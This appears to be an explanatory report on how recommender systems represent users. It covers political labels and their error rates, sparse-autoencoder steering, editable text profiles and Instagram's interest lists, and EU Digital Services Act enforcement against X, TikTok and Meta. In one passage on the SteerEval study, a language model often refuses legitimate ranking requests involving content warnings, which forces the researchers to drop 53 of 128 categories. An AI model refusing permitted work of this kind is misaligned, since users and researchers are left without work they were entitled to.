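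Some patterns may have no short description. *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter, in which every word of a message contributes a little to the decision. The paper quotes the computer scientist Paul Dourish, who describes what such systems learn as "inexpressible commonalities in millions of pieces of training data".

Labels can leave out a lot even in a tiny model. In the two-dimensional example, the user's score of 0.78 for item A is the sum of 0.72 from the first coordinate and 0.06 from the second. An analyst who could name only the second coordinate would have explained less than 8% of the score.

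One sign of this loss is a report in which every cluster has a neat name, or in which the named clusters contain far fewer items than the full set. The analyst should remove all the named directions together and report how well the rest of the model still predicts recommendations. If it does almost as well, the names cover little of what the predictions depend on. Unnamed clusters should stay in the report with a few typical examples and a neutral name, such as the Greek letters Peralta and colleagues use, which don't imply an explanation.

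### Who decides what counts as far left?

People can also reasonably disagree about the scales that all these labels depend on. Ameen and Healey describe −2 on their scale as "far-left". AllSides, which supplied the ratings, calls the category "Left" and says that it does not necessarily mean an outlet is extreme. On another AllSides scale, which runs from −6 to +6, −2 is "Lean Left". AllSides is not entirely consistent either, since its *New York Times (Opinion)* describes the newspaper's editorial board as "Far Left".

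Ratings of the New York Times show how much these choices can matter.

| Rating | Score | Scale | Distance from centre to left end | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides survey, news reports, 2022 | −1.32 | −9 to +9 | 15% | Lean Left |
| Ad Fontes Media | −7.82 | −42 to +42 | 19% | Skews Left |
| Ameen and Healey | −2 | −2 to +2 | 100% | Far-left |

The first row comes from a survey by AllSides (2022) in which people rated articles without knowing the outlet. The second comes from *The New York Times Bias and Reliability* by Ad Fontes Media, a rival rating company. The percentages are only a rough guide, because a step on one scale may not mean the same as a step on another.

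Part of the gap comes from having only five categories. An AllSides representative told Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, that outlets may fall between two of them. The gap also arises because AllSides' *Media Bias* rates the newspaper's news "Lean Left" and its opinion pages "Left", while Ameen and Healey needed one score for each website. They gave the whole newspaper −2, which matches the opinion pages, without explaining why.

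About 3,200 of the 22,936 citations on Bluesky were to the Times. Scoring it −1 would move the platform's average from −1.34 to about −1.20. This is a small change overall, but it could change the label of a single cluster. The left-leaning cluster about Biden and Israel scored −0.69, so it would become "neutral" if about a fifth of its citations were to the Times.

More data would not fix such an error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge text, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of posts, but if the Times is rated one point too far left, the same error recurs in every post that cites it.

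Bias ratings also depend on the raters' own politics. AllSides' *New Data Solidifies New York Times Bias Rating* (2020) describes a blind survey of over 2,000 people in which respondents on the right most often rated the Times as far left, while every other group most often chose "Lean Left". A single published rating hides this disagreement, so it should come with the results for each group of raters.

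Expert panels still rely on judgement. AllSides describes its reviewers' decisions as subjective and lets them override a rating if they all agree on the new number. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, and their votes may prompt a review but don't determine the rating.

Ratings also change over time. The New York Post was "Lean Right" in the 2022 survey, and AllSides now rates its news "Right". Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) defines its categories by the positions of current American elected officials, so an outlet's score could change when those officials' positions change, even if its journalism stays the same.

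### The case against legibility and transparency

Some critics think that trying to make complicated things readable is risky. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments simplify societies so that officials can count, tax and manage them. In one of his examples, German forestry officials came to see forests as quantities of timber and replanted them as rows of a single species. The first trees grew well, but later generations suffered because the officials had ignored the soil, insects and undergrowth that kept the forest healthy.

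One danger of labels is that a platform may redesign its feed to fit them. If a regulator required a certain spread of left-right scores, the platform would have a reason to vary those scores and nothing else. The feed could meet the requirement while showing people little about local issues, or only one view of the EU. This is a good argument against using one label as a target, but a weaker argument against using labels to investigate, because an investigator can drop a label that turns out to be misleading.

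Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose 2018 critique Rieder and Hofmann summarise, question the assumption that disclosure leads to insight and insight to good regulation. They also argue that people who call for transparency give too little thought to power. A woman who learns that a platform has labelled her "right-wing", for example, gains little if she cannot change the label and cannot leave the platform without losing her contacts.

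Rieder and Hofmann propose "observability" instead, meaning lasting arrangements for outsiders to study what platforms do. They object to the "snapshot logic" of most audits because a recommender changes as its users change, and even the company does not fully control or understand the results. Leerssen, in *Outside the Black Box*, lists four kinds of access they have in mind: agreements that give data to selected researchers, public tools that report automatically, interfaces for software developers, and data that researchers collect from the platform's pages. Leerssen also cautions that the word "observability" can suggest a direct view of the platform, even though people still have to select and interpret the data.

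Rieder and Hofmann are right that effects need monitoring over time, but monitoring still depends on labels. To find that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, Gauthier and colleagues needed a way to decide which posts were conservative. Long-term monitoring also needs consistent ratings. If 10% of the rated links in a feed go to the New York Post, and its rating rises from +1 to +2, the feed's average moves 0.1 points to the right although the feed has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every period with the same ratings, then repeating the analysis with the newer ones.

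### What an imperfect label still allows

People can challenge a platform with an imperfect label if they know how often it is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of right-wing posts as right-wing, but also 10% of all other posts. It labels 42% of the posts in an algorithmic feed as right-wing, compared with 26% in a feed sorted by time. The true share in each feed is

(labelled share − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10),

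which gives 40% for the algorithmic feed and 20% for the other. The label's errors made the gap look smaller, 16 points instead of 20.

This calculation assumes the same error rates in both feeds, which the company could dispute. For the true share to be 20% in both, the classifier would have to mislabel 30% of the other posts in the algorithmic feed, three times its usual rate. The two sides could settle this by checking a few hundred posts by hand. If the analyst had published the label without its error rates, the company could have dismissed the finding as subjective, and nobody could have shown whether the objection mattered.

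The same label would be much less suitable for decisions about individuals. If only 20 of every 100 posts are right-wing, 18 of them would be labelled correctly, but 8 of the other 80 would be labelled right-wing by mistake. Nearly a third of the posts labelled right-wing would therefore be mislabelled.

### What to publish with a label

Anyone who publishes a political or editorial label should give five facts with it. Ameen and Healey's labels serve as the example.

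- **Source:** who rated the known examples, in what words, and who chose the label's name. Here, AllSides rated 104 outlets, and Ameen and Healey changed "Left" to "far-left".
- **Date:** when the raters made their judgements, when the behaviour or posts occurred, and which version of the model the label describes. The posts are from May to October 2024, but the main text gives no date for the ratings.
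- **Population:** the country, the platform, and how people or posts came to be included. These were posts on Bluesky and Truth Social that the researchers found mainly through American political keywords and hashtags.
- **Error:** how well the label does on examples that played no part in making it, for each political group separately, and how much variation it hides. For single posts outside the seed clusters, the correlation with outlet ratings was 0.365.
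- **Unlabelled share:** how many users, items or dimensions have no direct evidence behind their label, or no label at all. About 96% of the posts cited no rated outlet.

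## Turning learned features into descriptions and controls

Even a well-tested label does little for someone who only wants to know why a post appeared or how to see fewer like it. Designers can show that person a representation as a notice beside a post, a map, a written profile or an adjustable control. In each case, it matters whether the display affects the recommendations or only describes them.

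| Form | What the person sees | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A reason for one post | Understanding one recommendation | The reason may leave out what mattered most |
| Map | A position among other people or topics | Comparing oneself with others | Closeness on the screen may mean little |
| Written profile | A few sentences or a list of interests | Spotting and correcting a mistake | Editing the text may not change the ranking |
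| Control | A named slider or switch | Asking for more or less of something | The name may not match the effect |

Stray and colleagues want notices such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" to explain honestly how the system chose the post, including the source of any data from outside the platform. They add that people also ask why a post they expected did not appear. An ordinary notice cannot answer that question because it is attached only to posts that were shown.

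People can easily read too much into maps of what a recommender has learned. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) maps a film recommender that works from written descriptions of people's tastes. The descriptions formed clear groups on the map, which the researchers labelled with typical words. But when they grouped 1,500 people by their positions in the model, the groups matched the genres those people had reviewed no better than chance. Romance fans made up 46% to 59% of every group, compared with 53% overall. The positions reflected the wording of the descriptions more than people's taste in films. A newsroom that shows readers a map should first check that people placed close together on it read similar things.

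### How a sparse autoencoder works

Notices and controls need parts of the representation that people can name, and a single latent dimension often mixes several topics. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses the representation as many features, of which only a few are active at once. A common version works like this:

1. Encode the user's list of numbers y as a longer list of activations, z = ReLU(W(y − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
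2. Keep the k largest activations and set the rest to 0. Call the result a.
3. Reconstruct the original list as ŷ = Da + b, where each column of D is the direction for one feature.
4. Name each feature from the items that activate it most.
5. Raise or lower a named feature, reconstruct the list again, and let the recommender rank items with it.

Training looks for the values of W, D, b and c that minimise

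‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ a,

which is the reconstruction error plus a small penalty on large activations. It uses no topics or names, so somebody has to add those afterwards.

To raise feature j, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, use the formula

ã = (1 − α)ā + αe(j).

Here ā is the user's activations scaled to add up to 1, e(j) is a list with a 1 for feature j and 0 everywhere else, and α sets the strength.

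Suppose a reader has two active features, "local news" at 0.6 and "football" at 0.4, and wants more articles about food. With α = 0.3, the activations become 0.42 for local news, 0.28 for football and 0.3 for food. An article's match with a feature is the inner product of the article's position and the feature's direction.

| Article | Match with local news | Match with football | Match with food | Score before | Score after |
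|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council budget | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Match report | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Restaurant review | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The restaurant review moves from last to first. The same arithmetic can supply a notice explaining a ranking. Before the change, "local news" contributed 0.54 of the council article's score of 0.58, so "because you read local news" would be an accurate reason for its position, unless a later ranking stage overrides the score.

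### Steering film recommendations

Spišák and colleagues trained SAEs on two public datasets. One has 160,776 people's ratings of 40,857 films from the site MovieLens, and the other has 571,355 people's plays of 41,140 songs. They placed the SAEs inside two kinds of recommender, a linear model called ELSA and a neural network called MultVAE, so that each recommender ranked items using the reconstructed list.

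On the film data, keeping only eight features per user preserved 87% of ELSA's ranking accuracy (nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for correct items near the top of the list). Keeping 32 preserved 94%, and a different training objective raised this to 97%. MultVAE was harder to reconstruct without losing accuracy. For ELSA, a list of eight features and their strengths is short enough to read and can hold most of the information needed to rank films for someone.

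The researchers named the features using tags from MovieLens users. They fed the model one film at a time, as if a user had watched nothing else, and recorded which features activated. For each tag, they added up each feature's activations over the films with that tag, giving less weight to features that responded to many tags. Tags such as "James Bond" and "Quentin Tarantino" mostly activated a small set of features, while "boring" activated a wide range.

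Some of the matches would make bad labels. One feature was the best match for "Edward Norton", "Anthony Hopkins", "FBI" and "Hannibal Lecter", because all four tags appear on films about Lecter, a fictional cannibal. Someone who turned up a control named "Edward Norton" would get more films about Lecter. A feature named after a politician could just as easily represent a single scandal.

The researchers demonstrated steering on a user who had watched 33 films and whose recommendations were mostly classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. With α at 0.15, raising the "Children" feature added *Toy Story*, and raising "David Lynch" added *Mulholland Drive*. Raising "Love story" added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing taste.

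In a linear model such as ELSA, raising a feature adds the same bonus to a given film for every user, just as "food" adds 0.27 to the restaurant review for every reader. The results are still personal because a share of each user's original profile remains. The paper contrasts this approach with methods that re-rank films in the same way for everyone, but the difference is smaller than that contrast suggests.

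Across many users, mild steering (α = 0.1) put more films with the target tag in ELSA's lists while keeping the lists relevant. Steering worked less well on MultVAE, and it failed completely with one of the two methods of matching tags to features, because that method matched many tags to the same feature.

Three details of the test made success easier. The researchers chose each user's target tag from films the user had liked but the model had not seen, so they always steered users towards something those users wanted. They used the same tags to name the features and to judge whether steering had worked. They also tested only raising a feature, although people unhappy with a feed often want less of something. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) gives some further support from a different type of recommender, where the effects of steering also matched the features'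 labels.

### Turning down popularity

Popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular, is a useful second case because it needs no tags. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, made up users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only unpopular ones. For each SAE feature they calculated

d = (average activation for popular − average for unpopular) ÷ typical spread.

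They then lowered the features with a positive d and raised those with a negative d, by an amount that grew with the size of d. An analyst could look for political features in the same way, using made-up users who read only left-wing or only right-wing outlets.

On a set of a million film ratings, adjusting all 4,096 features raised the share of recommendations that went to less popular films from 49% to 62% and reduced accuracy by about 5%. Random noise that reduced accuracy by a similar amount raised the share only to 55%. With just 1,024 features adjusted, the share was 51%, slightly below the 53% achieved with noise, though the noise reduced accuracy more. The clearest gain thus came from adjusting every feature at once, which is closer to shifting users along a direction than to adjusting a single named feature.

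Their follow-up, *From Insight to Intervention* (2026), applies the same adjustments to an equal number of randomly chosen features as a control, which the studies of political directions lacked. The table shows the share of all items that appeared in at least five recommendation lists.

| Dataset | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 56.5% | 47.9% |
| Beers | 29.4% | 24.1% |
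| Restaurants | 35.9% | 34.0% |

The choice of features clearly mattered for films and beers. For restaurants, the gap between chosen and random features is small, and with a stricter rule for choosing features, the random ones did slightly better (34.5% against 34.1%). The paper's claim that its method is consistently better is therefore too strong.

### Can the features be trusted?

*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data because nobody knows the correct features of a real recommender. The Amazon researchers defined 75 shopping habits, such as "dog lover" and "new parent". They had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers, each with two to six of these habits, and trained a recommender on the histories.

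The SAE recovered the directions of 73 of the 75 habits. It was less accurate at estimating how strong each habit was in a given shopper. The average cosine similarity between the estimated and true mixtures was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method. A control panel built this way could list the right interests but show many people the wrong levels for them.

An SAE can also split one habit across several features. In a simpler version of the test, merging features that pointed in similar directions raised the typical correlation with the true habit from about 0.35 to 0.70. Without merging, a person who turns down "gardening" might turn down only one of several gardening features and see little change.

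To name features in real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues showed a language model the histories of people who activated a feature and people who did not, then asked it to describe the difference and rate its confidence. They ignored names with a confidence below 0.6. The names suit analysts better than the people they describe. For example, one feature common among viewers of *Jurassic Park* was named "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster".

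The recommender never uses these features, so they only describe the representation. In Spišák and colleagues' design, every recommendation passes through the features, so they determine the ranking. A company that shows users SAE features should state which design it uses, because if the recommender doesn't use the features, a notice could describe a user's representation correctly and still give the wrong reason for recommending a post.

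### Profiles written in ordinary language

A more radical idea is to replace the numbers with text. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system write a short summary of a person's tastes, let the person edit it, and then recommend items from the summary alone.

In their illustration, a summary based on someone's film ratings includes "I don't like complicated movies" and says the person likes films about prison. The person deletes both statements and adds, among other things, a taste for refined romantic comedies and optimistic science fiction. The recommendations then change from *The Green Mile* to *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. The summary has to be short because people will not check a long one, but a short summary leaves out more of their tastes.

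If the text is the system's only information about a person, it might seem that editing it must change the recommendations. Mamie and van den Bergh found otherwise. They rebuilt the system from *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, which trains a language model to predict a person's rating of an item from their written profile. They then replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one whose favourite genre was crime and mystery. These are the average predicted ratings for 110 films of each genre:

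| Films | Romance profile | Crime profile |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | 4.155 |
| Action | 4.008 | 4.074 |
| Crime | 3.999 | 4.085 |

All three ratings rose by similar amounts, and romance remained the highest. Crime films went from 28% to 30% of the top 50, a change that could easily be due to chance. The model had used the profile mainly to estimate how generously the person rates films in general.

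The researchers blame the training. The model was trained on films that people had already chosen to watch and review, which did little to teach it which films a person would choose. When it had to rank a film that a user had liked against 99 others, it placed that film at the 51st to 54th percentile on average, hardly better than guessing. Ranking films by popularity reached the 70th percentile, and an ordinary recommender trained to rank films reached the 81st. The poor results therefore stem less from written profiles themselves than from this way of using them.

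Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested a wider range of edits. They added a sentence to a profile that asked for more or less of one kind of content, such as a genre or films in which a dog dies, then re-ranked 100 films, half of which had that content. They tested 94 kinds of content with ten users each. The following figures, calculated from their averages, show how far the films with that content moved in the ranking.

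| How the system ranks films | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | Up 2.4 places | Down 1.3 places |
| Similarity between profile and film descriptions | Up 3.2 places | Up 2.4 places |

The second system gave people more of what they had asked to avoid. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a topic in a profile, even negatively, makes the profile's text more similar to films about that topic. A designer who tested only requests for more of a topic would have preferred this system.

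The first system shifted rankings in the intended direction, but only slightly, and it had almost no effect for "the dog dies". One reason was that the model often lacked information about what happens in a film. When the researchers added that information to the descriptions, films with unwanted content fell by 8.4 places instead of 1.3. A newsroom would face the same problem if a reader asked for fewer articles that speculate about polls but nobody had tagged them.

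### Editable interests on Instagram

The largest test so far comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which shows people a list of interests that a language model has inferred from their activity. People can remove or add interests, and later inferences do not overwrite their choices.

Users (393 in total) reviewed 7,261 displayed interests and rated about 88.5% of them as accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41%) was that they had watched such videos without being interested in the subject.

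An accurate list of interests can still leave out most of what the system has learned. Meta's filter drops an inferred interest unless at least three actions support it. Profiles filtered this way kept only 28.7% of the interests in a fuller list that a language model had written for comparison. In a separate test, just over half of people's recorded activity matched at least one interest in their profile. "Your Algorithm" shows only some of the interests in this partial profile, and the rest of the recommender works with numbers that nobody sees.

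Adding an interest does have an effect. On average, people got a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so for randomly chosen users, Meta switched off the parts of the system that respond to new interests. This lowered the share by 33.5 percentage points. The experiment used a slightly narrower definition, but judging from the two numbers, nearly half of new interests would probably have got a matching video without any special treatment. Anyone who tests such a control by adding an interest and waiting for a result will overestimate its effect.

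The evidence on removing interests is thinner. Compared with the existing filter, an improved filter reduced the reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8% on the same day and 24% after four weeks. The paper does not report how often unwanted interests still came back.

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos more often and watched them for about 10% less time. A platform that ranks by watch time has a reason to weaken a control like this, even if people say they value the results. All these figures come from Meta's study of its own product, and outsiders would need access to that product to repeat the experiments.

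### Do people understand what they see?

There is much less evidence about understanding than about accuracy. Meta had reviewers judge whether each interest was correct but did not ask them how the list affects their feed. Zhou and colleagues simulated all their edits, and Spišák and colleagues had no human users either. The latter cite earlier studies in which people accepted recommendations more readily when they had some control, but people can accept a recommendation without understanding it.

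People's impressions of a written profile may be a poor guide to how well it works. *SciNUP* (2025), a study of written profiles for recommending scientific papers, cites a user study on music that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well it recommended songs. A company should therefore not offer users' satisfaction with the text as proof that the text affects their recommendations.

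Researchers could test understanding directly, with few resources, by showing people their profile, proposing an edit, and asking which of two posts would rise in the ranking as a result. If people guess no better than chance, the display has not helped them predict the system. If their predictions are sensible but the ranking does not change accordingly, the control is at fault.

### Political controls

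None of the studies described in this section tested a notice, written profile or control on political content. They used films, songs, shopping, beer and restaurants, and Meta gives no separate figures for political interests. The closest case comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had to drop 53 of 128 content warnings because the language model often refused or misunderstood requests about them, especially those involving prejudice, graphic images or mental health. A reader who asked such a system for less hostile coverage of migrants might have the same trouble.

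A visible political control also makes profiling explicit. A recommender may already place someone near right-wing accounts, but once a feature is named "right-wing", anyone with access to the data can search for people who score high on it. Kozaczuk and colleagues show how easy such searches could become. They typed plain-language requests into their system, including ones for new parents and people who had moved house. The shoppers it ranked highest were, on average, 5.3 times as likely as others to have reported the relevant life event in a survey. The method would also accept a request for "opponents of immigration", though they did not test one.

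The researchers acknowledge this risk and argue that named features also make sensitive information easier to find and remove. That is a fair point, but they overstate it when they claim that removal is impossible without such features, since researchers have already removed political directions from ordinary representations. Feature splitting also makes removal harder, because deleting the feature named "politics" may leave several others that carry the same information.

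A slider also creates new data. Someone who moves it towards "more left-wing news" gives the platform an explicit political preference that it previously had to guess, though they may only have wanted to see what the other side was reading. In a system like Meta's, that choice would stay on record until the person changed it. Designers can reduce the risk by using labels that describe the content instead of the person, such as "More from outlets you rarely read". This doesn't require anyone to declare a political side, and the platform could apply the setting for one session and then delete it.

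Hiding political labels gives people limited protection, because a feed can still depend on politics without showing the label. Meta checks each interest for sensitivity before displaying it, and shows an error message when someone tries to add one that fails the check. The paper does not specify whether political views count as sensitive. If they do, a user could find nothing about politics in the whole list and still get a feed that depends heavily on it.

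## What regulators can inspect, and when a learned profile is political data

A platform can leave politics out of the list of interests it shows users, but EU law lets regulators inspect more than that list. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, the European Commission can demand documents, explanations and access to algorithms. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

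### The DSA, task by task

| Task | What the law provides | Could it reach a representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions | No, users get only a description |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Large platforms must study the risks their recommenders create, at least once a year, and reduce them | Only if the company examines its own model |
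| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm checks compliance every year, at the platform's expense | Yes, auditors are entitled to all relevant data |
| Explanation on demand (Article 40) | Regulators can ask how a recommender works and how the company tested it | Yes, through the company's own account |
| Vetted researcher access (Article 40) | Approved researchers can get internal data to study risks to society | Possibly, if a national regulator agrees |
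| Inspection (Article 69) | Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and require access to algorithms | Yes |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, and make a company keep documents | Yes |

None of the Commission's 2026 announcements about TikTok, Meta and X discussed below mentions examining an embedding. The Commission could do so most directly under Articles 69 and 72, because both let it bring in outside experts. Asking for an explanation is easier, but a company that has never tested its embedding for politics can truthfully answer that it has no results.

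The Commission has used some of its powers to preserve evidence about X's recommender. In early 2025 it demanded internal documents on X's recommendation algorithms and ordered the company to keep information about future changes to them, according to heise online's *EU Commission extends proceedings against X*. A year later it extended an order on algorithms and illegal content. X must also keep all documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

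Documents alone may not be enough. X trains its live model continuously, so the embedding behind a feed in March will be gone by December unless someone saves a copy. An order aimed at the representation should therefore name:

- dated copies of the model, with the positions of a fixed sample of accounts and posts
- the ranking rules in force on the same dates
- logs of the candidates before and after ranking

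With this material and some accounts whose owners' politics are known, an expert could run the removal tests described earlier. The labels on those accounts are also political data, so the regulator needs a lawful way to get them, such as recruiting volunteers who agree to state their views.

### What counts as a main parameter?

Under Article 27, the main parameters must include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what people see, and the reasons for their relative importance. The article does not specify how to measure significance. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harms, found that auditors had defined "main parameters" differently. Two platforms can therefore pass Article 27 audits after quite different tests.

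Suppose a platform gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. One auditor reads the weights and ranks replies as the most important signal. Another switches off each signal in turn and counts how many of the top ten posts change. Switching off likes changes six posts and switching off replies changes one, because people like far more posts than they reply to, so this auditor ranks likes first. The second method fits the wording of the law better, since it measures what determines the result.

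It is less clear whether a learned political direction could be a main parameter. If removing it changed the top of the recommendation list more than removing any signal the platform had disclosed, there would be a good case for listing it as one. The platform could reply that the direction is only a product of follows and likes, which its terms already mention. Both descriptions would be accurate, but users would learn that their feed depends on their politics only if the platform disclosed the direction itself.

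An audit could settle the factual part of this dispute, because auditors can ask for the model and run removal tests on it. A positive audit opinion is weak evidence about the representation unless the report defines "main parameters", describes the tests, and states whether the auditor ran them or relied on the company's results. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, although the DSA sets rules on independence.

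### Researcher access since the 2025 delegated act

Article 40 gives researchers two rights. The simpler one covers public data, such as posts and their like counts. The other lets vetted researchers request internal data. It became usable in October 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules adopted by the Commission) took effect.

To get internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to send the platform a formal request. For X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube, that country is Ireland. Once it receives the request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The delegated act's examples of what researchers can request include data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features.

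A request for the positions of a sample of accounts seems to fit those examples. Researchers would have to show why they need the positions to study a risk such as harm to elections, and why a record of recommendations would not be enough. Test results could be even more useful, because if a platform has already compared feeds with and without some signal, researchers could learn the signal's effect without handling anyone's embedding.

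The Commission's main public disputes over researcher access have concerned the simpler right, access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made this data too hard to get, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason. X then proposed an action plan, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026.

Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen researchers faster, give those who qualify free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to scrape it. It will also improve its advertising archive. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes. That deadline is more than three years after the DSA's strictest duties first applied to X. The company must then submit an independent audit of the changes.

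The European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points for X. The Board's objection matters because the audit is how outsiders will learn whether access has improved.

Public data would help researchers calculate baselines, but it does not include a record of which posts X showed to whom. The plan as announced does not address the recommender and was not based on any evidence about it.

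A separate investigation covers X's recommender systems. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and extended it in January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It now also covers the effects of the Grok-based recommender, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* explains. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks. Those risks include effects on civic debate and elections, so a political direction in the embedding would be relevant, but the Commission would still have to connect the direction to some harm.

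### TikTok: a case built without the algorithm

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers TikTok's assessment of this risk and its attempts to reduce it. Officials believed the finding was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

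According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the complaint was about repetition. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

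That is reasonable for this complaint, because if a feed keeps returning to sadness after someone taps "not interested", the problem is visible on the screen, whatever the coordinates behind it. According to Martin, the Commission found that the button stopped working after a while and that refreshing the feed helped only briefly. It also considered TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos, ineffective.

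The officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests. TikTok can examine the evidence and challenge it, but other researchers cannot repeat the tests from what has been made public. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the methods after the case ends.

TikTok's own risk assessment is public. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that TikTok recognised the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content" in the 2025 edition, but rated it as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. TikTok rated the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. A reader cannot work out how much of either rating is due to the recommender, or whether the risk differs between children and adults.

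A more basic problem is that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola points out, removals cannot show whether it works. If people saw 20 sad videos in every 200 without dispersion and 18 with it, TikTok could double its removals of rule-breaking videos without changing either number.

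TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing their feeds with everyone else's would show how much the changes reduced repetition. A regulator can ask for this kind of comparison under Article 40.

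The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. This might reduce rabbit holes, but it would not necessarily remove politics from the representation. Following an account is an explicit choice, and the Left-Right direction in the reconstruction of X's embedding came mostly from follows.

Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide revenue. The Commission is also trying to turn part of the case into a general rule. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

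### Meta: evidence about design

The July finding on Meta concerned features that encourage people to keep scrolling, including "highly personalised" recommendations on Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists Meta's risk assessments, internal data and documents, answers to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts as evidence. The Commission had used the same kinds of evidence in February for a finding on TikTok's addictive design, according to its announcement.

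It is hard to judge from this how much the Commission learned about Meta's recommender. "Internal data" could mean detailed tests of the ranking model or a table of how long teenagers stay online at night. The only specific shortcomings the Commission describes are that Meta failed to consider things such as the effects of autoplay and infinite scroll, and that its safeguards are easy to dismiss.

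The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Anyone checking compliance would need a definition of that phrase. If Meta halved the weight on predicted comments and doubled the weight on predicted watch time, for example, the two sides could disagree about whether the system had become less engagement-oriented. Compliance with a measurable target, such as less night-time use among teenagers in a randomised test, would be harder to dispute.

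Some lawyers doubt whether the DSA supports such demands. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision mainly strategic and symbolic. The DSA does not ban autoplay or engagement-based recommendations. The Commission has to show that the design creates a serious risk to society and that Meta's response was inadequate, so causal evidence is likely to matter a great deal if Meta goes to court.

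Like TikTok, Meta can inspect the file and reply before any final decision. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still under way in July.

### Inspection powers in Britain and China

Under Britain's Online Safety Act (2023), the regulator Ofcom can require a company to let it watch algorithms remotely in real time, and to run tests while it watches. It can also appoint an outside expert to report on a company's systems, and enter premises to carry out an audit. An Ofcom expert could in principle ask a platform to recompute a feed with one direction removed.

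The purpose of the inspection limits what Ofcom can ask for. The Online Safety Act is mainly about illegal content and the protection of children, so Ofcom could use a removal test to check whether a direction steers teenagers towards self-harm content. It would have much weaker grounds to search generally for Left-Right profiles of adults, which would be a matter for Britain's privacy regulator.

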